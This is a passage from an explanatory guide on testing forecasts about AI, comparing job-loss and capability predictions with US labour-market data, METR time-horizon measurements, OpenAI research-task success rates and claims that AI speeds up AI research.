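- A forecast in which each doubling is quicker than the last assumes either that r is above 1 or that companies will keep adding chips and staff faster than ideas get harder to find. If AI's own work accounts for all of the acceleration, doublings that each take 10% less time imply an r of about 1.15 when β is 1.
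- A forecast that expects an explosion as soon as AI can do all AI research assumes that r will stay above 1 for many doublings. If it leaves out computing power, it also assumes that AI researchers can manage with few experiments, or that small, cheap experiments will be enough.
- A forecast that rules out an explosion because chips are scarce assumes a low ceiling, such as the twofold limit at ρ = −1. At ρ = −0.2 the same argument allows progress 30 times as fast as today's.

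If the forecaster's assumptions are unclear, it helps to ask how long the first and fifth doublings after full automation would take, and how many more chips the company would have by the fifth. Someone who answers 12 months, 7 months and no additional chips is assuming an r of about 1.2, and should be able to explain why experiments wouldn't slow the research down.

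## Compare job forecasts with labour-market data

If AI eliminated a large share of jobs in the sequence Axios described, companies would stop hiring before they replaced existing staff, so young people would find it harder to get work well before unemployment rose. The figures below are for the United States, which most of the forecasts are about.

### Unemployment

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.2% in September 2026 to 4.1% in October, according to *US labour market regains ground as job growth surges* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US job growth sluggish in November; unemployment rate hits four-year high* (2025) reported a rate of 4.6% for November 2025. When the rate was a little over 4%, Amodei forecast that it would reach 10–20% by May 2030. If it had risen steadily from then to reach 10% by that date, it would have been about 5.8% in October 2026.

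To reach 10% by the deadline, unemployment now has to rise by an average of 0.14 percentage points a month for 43 months. But the forecast doesn't specify a steady rise. The table shows three illustrative paths to 10%. In the second, AI-caused unemployment doubles every six months. In the third, unemployment doesn't rise until a two-year recession begins in May 2028.

| Date | Steady rise | Doubling every six months | Recession from May 2028 |
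|---|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| May 2028 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| May 2029 | 8.4% | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| May 2030 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

On the second path, AI would have added less than 0.1 percentage points to unemployment by now, too little to distinguish from ordinary monthly changes. Even in May 2028 the rate would be lower than it was in November 2025. The third path requires a rise of about 0.25 points a month, close to the pace of the Great Recession, when unemployment went from 5% to 10% in 22 months. The October figure is therefore evidence against a steady rise, but it is little evidence for or against a late one.

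The unemployment rate is also a poor test of moderate forecasts, because it would hardly move even if they were right. Goldman's forecast of 1.5 million displaced workers a year works out to 125,000 a month. If each took three months to find another job, about 375,000 extra people would be unemployed at any time, which would raise the unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

Unemployment can stay low for reasons unrelated to AI. WSOC-TV's *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that lower immigration and the retirement of baby boomers have left fewer people competing for work, and that some economists think unemployment could hold steady with almost no new jobs. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is a useful check, since it falls when people give up looking for work and retirement has little effect on it.

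New claims for unemployment benefits are a quicker guide to layoffs. ETV Bharat's *US Unemployment Claims Tumble To 181,000, Lowest Since 1969* (2026) reports the total for the last week of November. One economist warned that the Thanksgiving holiday makes that week's number unreliable, but claims had not passed 230,000 in any week of 2026. Mass layoffs would push claims up sharply. If firms instead hired fewer graduates, claims might not rise at all, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim.

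### The mix of occupations

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks how much the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. If clerks fell from 10% to 7% of all workers and nurses rose from 5% to 8%, the index would be 3%. In October 2025 the Lab found that the mix had changed only about one percentage point more than over a similar period in the early years of the internet. Some of the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

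If Goldman's forecast is right and all the displaced workers move to different occupations, the index should rise by up to 9 points over ten years, on top of the usual changes. The extra rise would be visible within a few years. However, the index could miss a firm that stops hiring junior accountants but keeps its senior ones, because both belong to the same occupation. Detecting that change requires data on workers' ages.

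### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many US employers. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. For each age band, they then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022.

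Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so the gap does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of young people's jobs in these occupations. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample, who make up less than a tenth of the workers, fell by only about 2%. Employment across all ages rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

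On the study's current measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The first version of the study reported a 13% decline in August 2025, but it used a different method, so comparing that figure with the latest one exaggerates the growth. If the gap kept widening at four percentage points every 11 months, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would fall short of Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear, though the gap could start to widen faster.

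The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If AI is the cause, it has so far taken the place of new hires and displaced few existing workers. Lambert and Schindler's paper on remote work, discussed below, cites research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that also found slower hiring of junior workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note one partial exception, a study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California.

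The best evidence that AI plays a part comes from how people use it. Anthropic's data separate tasks that people hand over to Claude from tasks they work on with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over was common, but they found no similar pattern of decline where people mostly worked with Claude. Higher interest rates alone, for instance, would probably not produce that difference.

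### Remote work and other rival explanations

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI. They tend to need more education, and more of them can be done from home. To allow for such differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, in firms that the researchers could follow from 2018.

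| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17 points |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | 8 points, not clearly different from zero |

Allowing for education halves the gap. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, which may have made employers less keen on recent graduates regardless of AI. But AI may also be best at the written, standardised knowledge that people learn at university, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. Education can't explain the whole gap, because among occupations in which few workers have degrees, the most exposed also declined.

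Some of the change began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost ground. Young people's relative employment in these occupations has fallen by roughly 30 points since mid-2020. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took relative employment below its earlier level. The decline continued for more than three years after that gain had disappeared.

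The gap may also be smaller nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth lagged by 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true value of the survey figure could be zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement* that most of the difference between the two sources arises in education, health care and public administration, and that changes to the survey's population weights explain part of it.

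The most direct challenge comes from *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), which argues that many studies mistake the effects of remote work for those of AI. New recruits who rarely see their colleagues learn more slowly and are harder to supervise, so firms may prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

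They first tested AI exposure and remote work separately. On either measure, moving from an occupation well below average to one well above average predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

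The timing gives this view some support. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of new hires began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Both explanations could be true if, as the title suggests, remote work split office jobs into separate written tasks that AI could later take over.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's test as closely as they could on the ADP payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted fewer young people among new hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and judged whether a job was junior, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used workers' ages. If a firm gave 24-year-olds more senior titles, it would appear to hire fewer juniors in the CV data but not in the payroll data.

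Among jobs that people can't easily do from home, young people's employment still grew more slowly in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work doesn't readily explain this. But other studies support Lambert and Schindler, who cite an estimate by Emanuel and colleagues that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019. Temple University (2026) reports a working paper by the economist Joshua Mask that also points to remote work and finds no consistent harm to new workers in AI-exposed occupations.

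On this evidence, AI probably explains some of the 19% gap, but not all of it. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI on employment. Their data end in 2025, and they studied only how firms divide hiring between junior and senior staff. If AI cut hiring at both levels by the same proportion, the junior share wouldn't change.

### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. According to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German article on the firm's figures, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, about 21% of the total. In November the share was 28%, or 20,992 cuts. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that the November number was more than 16 times October's, so employers can have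 attributed only about 3% of October's cuts to AI.

A few large companies can cause such a jump. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) notes that Procter & Gamble announced plans in November to cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Ohio, where the company is based, had 15,790 announced cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. This plan may therefore account for much of November's AI total.

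Announced cuts can overstate AI's role. Procter & Gamble has until 2030 to carry out its plan, could meet part of it by not replacing people who retire, and may change its mind. Employers also choose which reason to give for cuts. A company with falling sales may prefer to cite AI because investors like to hear that the company is becoming more efficient. Another may cut staff to pay for AI investments, even though AI can't yet do those employees' work.

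AI's share of announced cuts also depends on how many cuts are attributed to other causes. Cuts attributed to AI rose 160% from the same months of 2025, while total cuts fell 41%, partly because government cuts fell 92%. AI's share therefore rose from about 5% to 21%. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, the share would have been 12%.

How these figures compare with the banks' forecasts depends on the method. At the 2026 pace, employers would announce about 155,000 AI cuts a year, a tenth of Goldman's 1.5 million displaced workers. But this leaves out employers that never announce their cuts, and Challenger's count covers fewer than 4% of the roughly 20 million layoffs and dismissals in the United States each year. Applying AI's 21% share of announced cuts to all 20 million would give 4.2 million, more than in JPMorgan's scenario. That estimate is far too high, because many layoffs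 happen in restaurants, shops and construction, where AI can do little of the work.

It also leaves out jobs that employers stop filling. A firm that doesn't replace a junior analyst has no job cut to announce, and nobody claims unemployment benefits as a result. Announced hiring plans don't provide the missing information. They rose by 36% in 2026, but about 72% of them were for seasonal jobs, such as holiday warehouse work.

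The trend over several quarters is more informative than any one month. If AI were displacing many workers, job cuts attributed to it should keep rising and spread beyond technology companies. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) offers some sign of this, quoting Andy Challenger as saying that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI too. But one month isn't enough to establish a trend, especially a month with a very large announcement.

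AI also creates jobs, and these are just as hard to count. WSOC-TV reports that factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, helped by data-centre construction. These figures don't show whether AI created more jobs than it eliminated. Although their total exceeds the 142,393 announced AI cuts, many of the new jobs had nothing to do with AI, and the announced cuts are plans rather than actual changes in employment. Construction jobs may also disappear once the data centres are finished.

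### How much firms use AI, and what they get from it

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to figures from the Census Bureau's regular survey available in August 2026. Large displacement of workers would require a rapid rise in AI use, but that rise alone wouldn't be enough. A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or AI software answers every customer call. The survey also counts firms rather than workers, so a small shop can count as much as a large bank.

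Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, tried to measure how widely AI is used within each occupation. They matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to the tasks in a US government list of occupations. Only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use in at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with 4% in an earlier study using Anthropic's data.

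Both estimates are probably too low for late 2026. Somerstep and colleagues used conversations with older models, from people who had been given free access, so their data don't include the AI that companies build into their own software. But Suleyman forecasts that AI will fully automate most computer-based tasks by August 2027, and for firms to be doing this in practice, the professions he named would have to use AI far more deeply.

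Heavy use doesn't guarantee much more output either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. As at AI companies, the steps that AI doesn't speed up, such as code review, probably limit the gain.

A job-loss forecast depends heavily on the measure of productivity it uses. Suppose a company wants to produce the same amount as before with fewer developers. A forecaster who treated the 180% rise in coding activity as the productivity gain would predict that the company needs only 36 of every 100 developers, a 64% cut. One who used the 30% rise in releases would predict that it needs 77, a 23% cut. Even 23% could be too high if demand for software grows.

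### What a growing economy can hide

Lichtenberg reports that two Goldman teams concluded, a year apart, that companies put off automation layoffs until recessions. One team pointed to the recovery after the dot-com crash, when output began growing again before employment did. Briggs also found that productivity gains from technology raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more when unemployment was already rising.

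Still, Goldman's figures suggest that a normal recession would not be enough to fulfil the most extreme forecasts. Briggs found that with earlier technologies, exposed occupations lost an extra 4% of their jobs for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. If AI followed that pattern, a three-point rise would lead exposed occupations to lose an extra 12% of their jobs over five years. AI would need to have a much larger effect than those technologies did to eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

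A forecaster could use the same argument to explain away any number of years with little sign of job losses from AI. Writing down beforehand what the next recession should look like helps prevent this. If Goldman is right, exposed occupations should lose more jobs than less exposed ones, by a wider margin than in earlier recessions, and most of those jobs should not return when the economy recovers. If exposed occupations shrink and recover like the rest, the argument is wrong.

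The low unemployment rate rules out the claim that AI has already put a large share of Americans out of work. Continued low unemployment would also become stronger evidence against Amodei's forecast as the deadline approaches. If unemployment is still 4.1% in May 2029, it will have to rise by almost half a percentage point a month to reach 10% by May 2030, about twice as fast as in the Great Recession.

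## Compare capability forecasts with measured performance

Employment figures lag behind what AI can do because firms take time to adopt it. Tests show sooner whether AI systems are gaining the abilities that forecasts assume, but the results depend heavily on the tasks. On METR's benchmark, the best models complete many tasks that take a person most of a day or longer. On everyday research work inside OpenAI and Google, one analysis found that they reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes or less. Basing a forecast on one of these results instead of the other can move the predicted date by years.

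### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is a measure of difficulty. It doesn't show how long an AI can keep working, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
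2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter reading.

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

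The two readings can be far apart. For Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness of the curve. The two published readings imply a k of about 0.58. The model's chance of success is then roughly 70% on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour task, so it doesn't suddenly start to fail at its horizon.

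A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its time horizon. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. A user who learns which tasks the model reliably completes can rely on it for those more than the 50% suggests.

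In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar, and that a graph of it doesn't address unreliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. If the curve for Opus 4.5 held at the extremes, the model's 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. But METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

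METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of ways the tasks differ from real work, among them that they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with and that few require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people and drew them from too narrow a group. That could make any one horizon wrong by a large factor, but an error that changed all task times by the same factor would not affect the doubling time.

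### METR's November 2026 update

By spring 2026, the best models had nearly exceeded what the benchmark could measure. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the benchmark had too few long tasks to show where a model starts to fail. On 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure".

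The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Long tasks are expensive to time, since having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. Horizons for the strongest models therefore depend more on estimated human completion times than earlier horizons did.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. On the original plot, time horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. Models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring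 philosophical arguments.

Models are also improving at this kind of work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The unevenness probably arises because companies train models by reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can check the answer within minutes, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found the same pattern when it analyzed whether AI progress has accelerated. The three measures that showed an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautioned that other abilities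 may not have sped up as much.

The measured trend is therefore better evidence for when an automated coder will arrive than for when an automated AI researcher will, because a researcher also has to choose what to try.

METR has also tested a way of measuring open-ended work that doesn't require a pass mark. In July 2026, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* described the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR applied it to the test mentioned earlier, in which agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1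 were noise. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and the agents started from a version that volunteers had already improved many times.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI covers a wider range of abilities than METR's tasks. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it combined 37 benchmarks as of spring 2026. A model can therefore still get a meaningful score after it has mastered one of them. Readers can use the score to compare two models or follow the trend, but it has no natural unit, so they can't tell from a score of 160 which jobs the model could do.

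The choice of benchmarks affects the measured trend. Todd reports that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch's index, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months. His best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks. METR later found that progress on Anthropic's index had nearly doubled in speed. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that the index measures easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

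OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR's 80% time horizon has doubled with each increase of about five ECI points. If that relationship still holds, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points a year. Forecasters use this conversion to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't tested, but these estimates aren't separate evidence for the trend because they are calculated from the index.

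### Success rates on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often AI agents succeed at the tasks the company's own researchers give them. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The kind of task affected agents' success more than its length did. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, a difference of 54 percentage points. The difference between the two task lengths in October was 11 points. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader groups of tasks, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for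 building research infrastructure.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to challenge the forecasts. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's data imply because he adjusted for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show how fast the task length is growing.

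Naam finds that horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google, which implies estimated 80% horizons of about 9 and 6 hours. He describes METR's chart as reaching 4 hours at 80% success, with Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his OpenAI figure, so roughly half of the 33-fold ratio depends on the conversion from ECI scores to horizons.

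He also argues that the gap is widening, because the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than the METR trend would predict. As a rough check, the last two rows below come from drawing METR's kind of curve through the success rates OpenAI published for two bands of task length, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time per doubling |
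|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Task length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Task length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

The task length at 80% success barely grew, as Naam argues, but the length at 50% success doubled almost as fast as METR's horizons. Both results come from the same four percentages. The 80% result is less certain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either band. Its match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted the data and this calculation uses unadjusted data.

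### How both sets of figures can be right

METR's times come from people new to the task. It compares them to new hires or freelancers, who have to read the code and work out how the project is organised before starting. Naam notes that an expert in the field could often finish much faster, by an estimated factor of up to ten. At a factor of ten, a 4-hour METR task might take an experienced employee 24 minutes, not far from Naam's 16. If the factor is only three, the task would take 80 minutes, and most of the gap between METR's and Naam's figures would have some other cause.

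Real requests are also less clear than METR's tasks. A researcher might ask an agent to "fix the evaluation" without saying which one. Unclear requests cause failures on short tasks as well as long ones, so they reduce the 80% horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time) far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests fail because they are unclear, whatever their length. To reach 80% overall, the agent must succeed at 94% of the rest (0.80 ÷ 0.85). On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, this cuts the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to about 2.5 minutes, while the 50% horizon falls only from 4.8 hours to 2.6 hours.

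This may explain why Naam found such a large gap at 80%. The gap's implications for forecasts depend on what causes most of the failures. If the main causes are unclear requests and faulty tools, companies could fix some of them without a better model, and the 80% length could rise quickly. It probably won't rise quickly if the main cause is poor judgment.

Measured performance also depends on how the work is scored. Code may pass automatic tests but be so hard to maintain that a colleague would reject it. METR found that agents score substantially lower when it judges their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The method in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's earlier report from September, also has weaknesses. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, the task lengths were estimates of how long a person would take, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome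 was unclear. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Researchers also change what they ask agents to do. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress, or learn which requests are hopeless and stop making them, which would exaggerate it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise in success. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

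Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about what this means. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on them. Naam says that METR understood the difference between its tasks and real work, and that *AI 2027* expected a significant gap. He objects that the gap turned out to be much larger than tenfold.

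### How the starting point changes the date

A forecaster might ask when AI will be able to complete a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The table shows how long AI would take to reach that level from four starting points. A doubling every 3.6 months is close to the faster pace implied by the ECI, and a doubling every seven months is the pace Kwa and colleagues found.

| Starting point | Success rate | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
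|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, METR's tasks | 50% | 7 | 25 months | 49 months |
| 4 hours, METR's tasks | 80% | 9 | 32 months | 63 months |
| 16 minutes, OpenAI's research tasks | 80% | 13 | 46 months | 90 months |
| 9 minutes, Google's research tasks | 80% | 14 | 49 months | 96 months |

Using 16 minutes instead of 16 hours adds 21 months at the faster pace, but the two figures use different success rates and different tasks. Raising the success rate on METR's tasks from 50% to 80% accounts for about 7 of those months, and switching from METR's tasks to OpenAI's accounts for the other 14.

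A 60-fold difference in the starting point therefore delays the date by less than two years if the length keeps doubling every 3.6 months. The doubling time matters more. If the 80% length on OpenAI's tasks doubles every 19 months, as the rough calculation above suggests, it would reach a year in about 20 years. The 50% length on the same tasks would reach that length in about four years. Seven months of data is too little to show which trend will last, so a forecaster who quotes either date should also give the other.

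A forecast's endpoint also has to be measured on the same kind of work as its starting point. Kokotajlo requires a one-year horizon for an automated coder partly because he expects AI to do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. Someone who starts from a 16-minute horizon on real work and still requires a full year counts that gap twice. If completing real tasks of one working month (167 hours) with 80% success were enough, getting there would take about nine doublings, or 33 months at the faster pace. If tasks of one working week were enough, it would take about seven doublings, or 26 months.

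The doublings could also get quicker. Todd reports that many people expect this. They reason that an AI that can plan and correct errors well enough for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months. A reader of his essay replied that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can build a large feature can't necessarily lead a project that takes years. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a curve with ever-faster doublings. This finding covers only past progress, on tasks much shorter than the ones in dispute.

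### Tests on paid work

Job forecasts need evidence from a wider range of occupations. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals compared an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

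The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tested AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including work in animation, architecture and game development. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* reported that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

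Both results can be accurate. Each GDPval task requires one document or file and comes with instructions and background material. A freelance project may require several files that work together, often in formats that language models handle badly, such as video and three-dimensional designs. One serious fault can make the whole delivery unusable. If AI does each part of a project acceptably 71% of the time, and the parts succeed or fail independently, only 18% of five-part projects will have no faulty part.

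Neither score translates directly into a share of jobs lost. A professional whose work is rated below a model's on one GDPval task still meets clients, decides what work needs doing and takes responsibility for mistakes. An agent that fails a freelance project may still do half the work, letting the freelancer finish in half the time.

Whether AI saves money depends as much on the cost of checking its work as on its success rate. Suppose a task costs $200 when a person does it, an AI attempt costs $5, and checking the result costs $30. If the AI fails, the firm pays a person to redo the task. At 50% success the average cost is $135 (5 + 30 + 0.5 × 200), so the firm saves money. At 10% success the average is $215, which is more than paying a person from the start. If checking costs $120, as it might for a legal contract, the average at 50% success is $225, and the AI must succeed more than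 62.5% of the time to save money. Marcus's objection about reliability is therefore strongest where mistakes are hard to find or expensive to correct.

Suleyman forecasts that AI will fully automate most computer-based tasks by August 2027, meaning that people would do no part of those tasks. OpenAI's researchers have early access to advanced models and the skill to use them well, yet in October 2026 their agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. For the forecast to come true, agents in ordinary law and accounting firms would have to do better than that within ten months.

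## Check claims that AI is already speeding up AI research

Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027 largely because of what METR measured inside Anthropic. AI companies also publish other evidence that AI speeds up their research, and most of it is much weaker. The share of code that AI writes is the weakest evidence, and staff estimates of their own uplift are a little better. Ratings of how much research AI leads come next, then controlled trials, then the pace at which a company's models improve. The forecasts are about how much faster a whole company makes progress, and only the pace of improvement measures that. Even then, someone has to work out how much of the change AI caused.

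### How much code AI writes

Google says AI writes 75% of its new code, and Anthropic says AI writes over 80% of its own. Such a share is compatible with almost any change in speed. If engineers write as much code as before and AI writes four times that amount, AI's share is 80% and total output has grown fivefold. AI's share could also be 80% with no change in total output, if engineers spend all the time they save checking AI's work.

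The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that if each line were as useful and concise as before 2025, the eightfold rise would imply an uplift of more than 2 for Anthropic's researchers in every standard economic model he tried.

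To see why, suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double her time for the other work, so she would finish twice as many projects and need twice as much code. A commenter on Kwa's post describes the same limit. If she produces eight times as much code, either much of the extra code is of little use, or it replaces some of the other work. For example, she might test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

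Economists often assume that two inputs can partly replace each other. If the inputs have equal weights, output then grows with the square root of each, so eight times as much code gives an uplift of 2.8 (√8). If three-quarters of that code adds nothing, the amount of useful code only doubles, and the uplift is 1.4 (√2). Kwa's result therefore depends on the quality of AI's code, which he assumed rather than measured. He notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

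### From one person's speed to a company's

Amdahl's law applies to one person's working day as well as to a project. If AI makes a researcher ten times faster at half of her work and doesn't affect the rest, she works 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as fast overall. Someone who notices the tenfold gain many times a day can easily overlook how much time the other tasks take.

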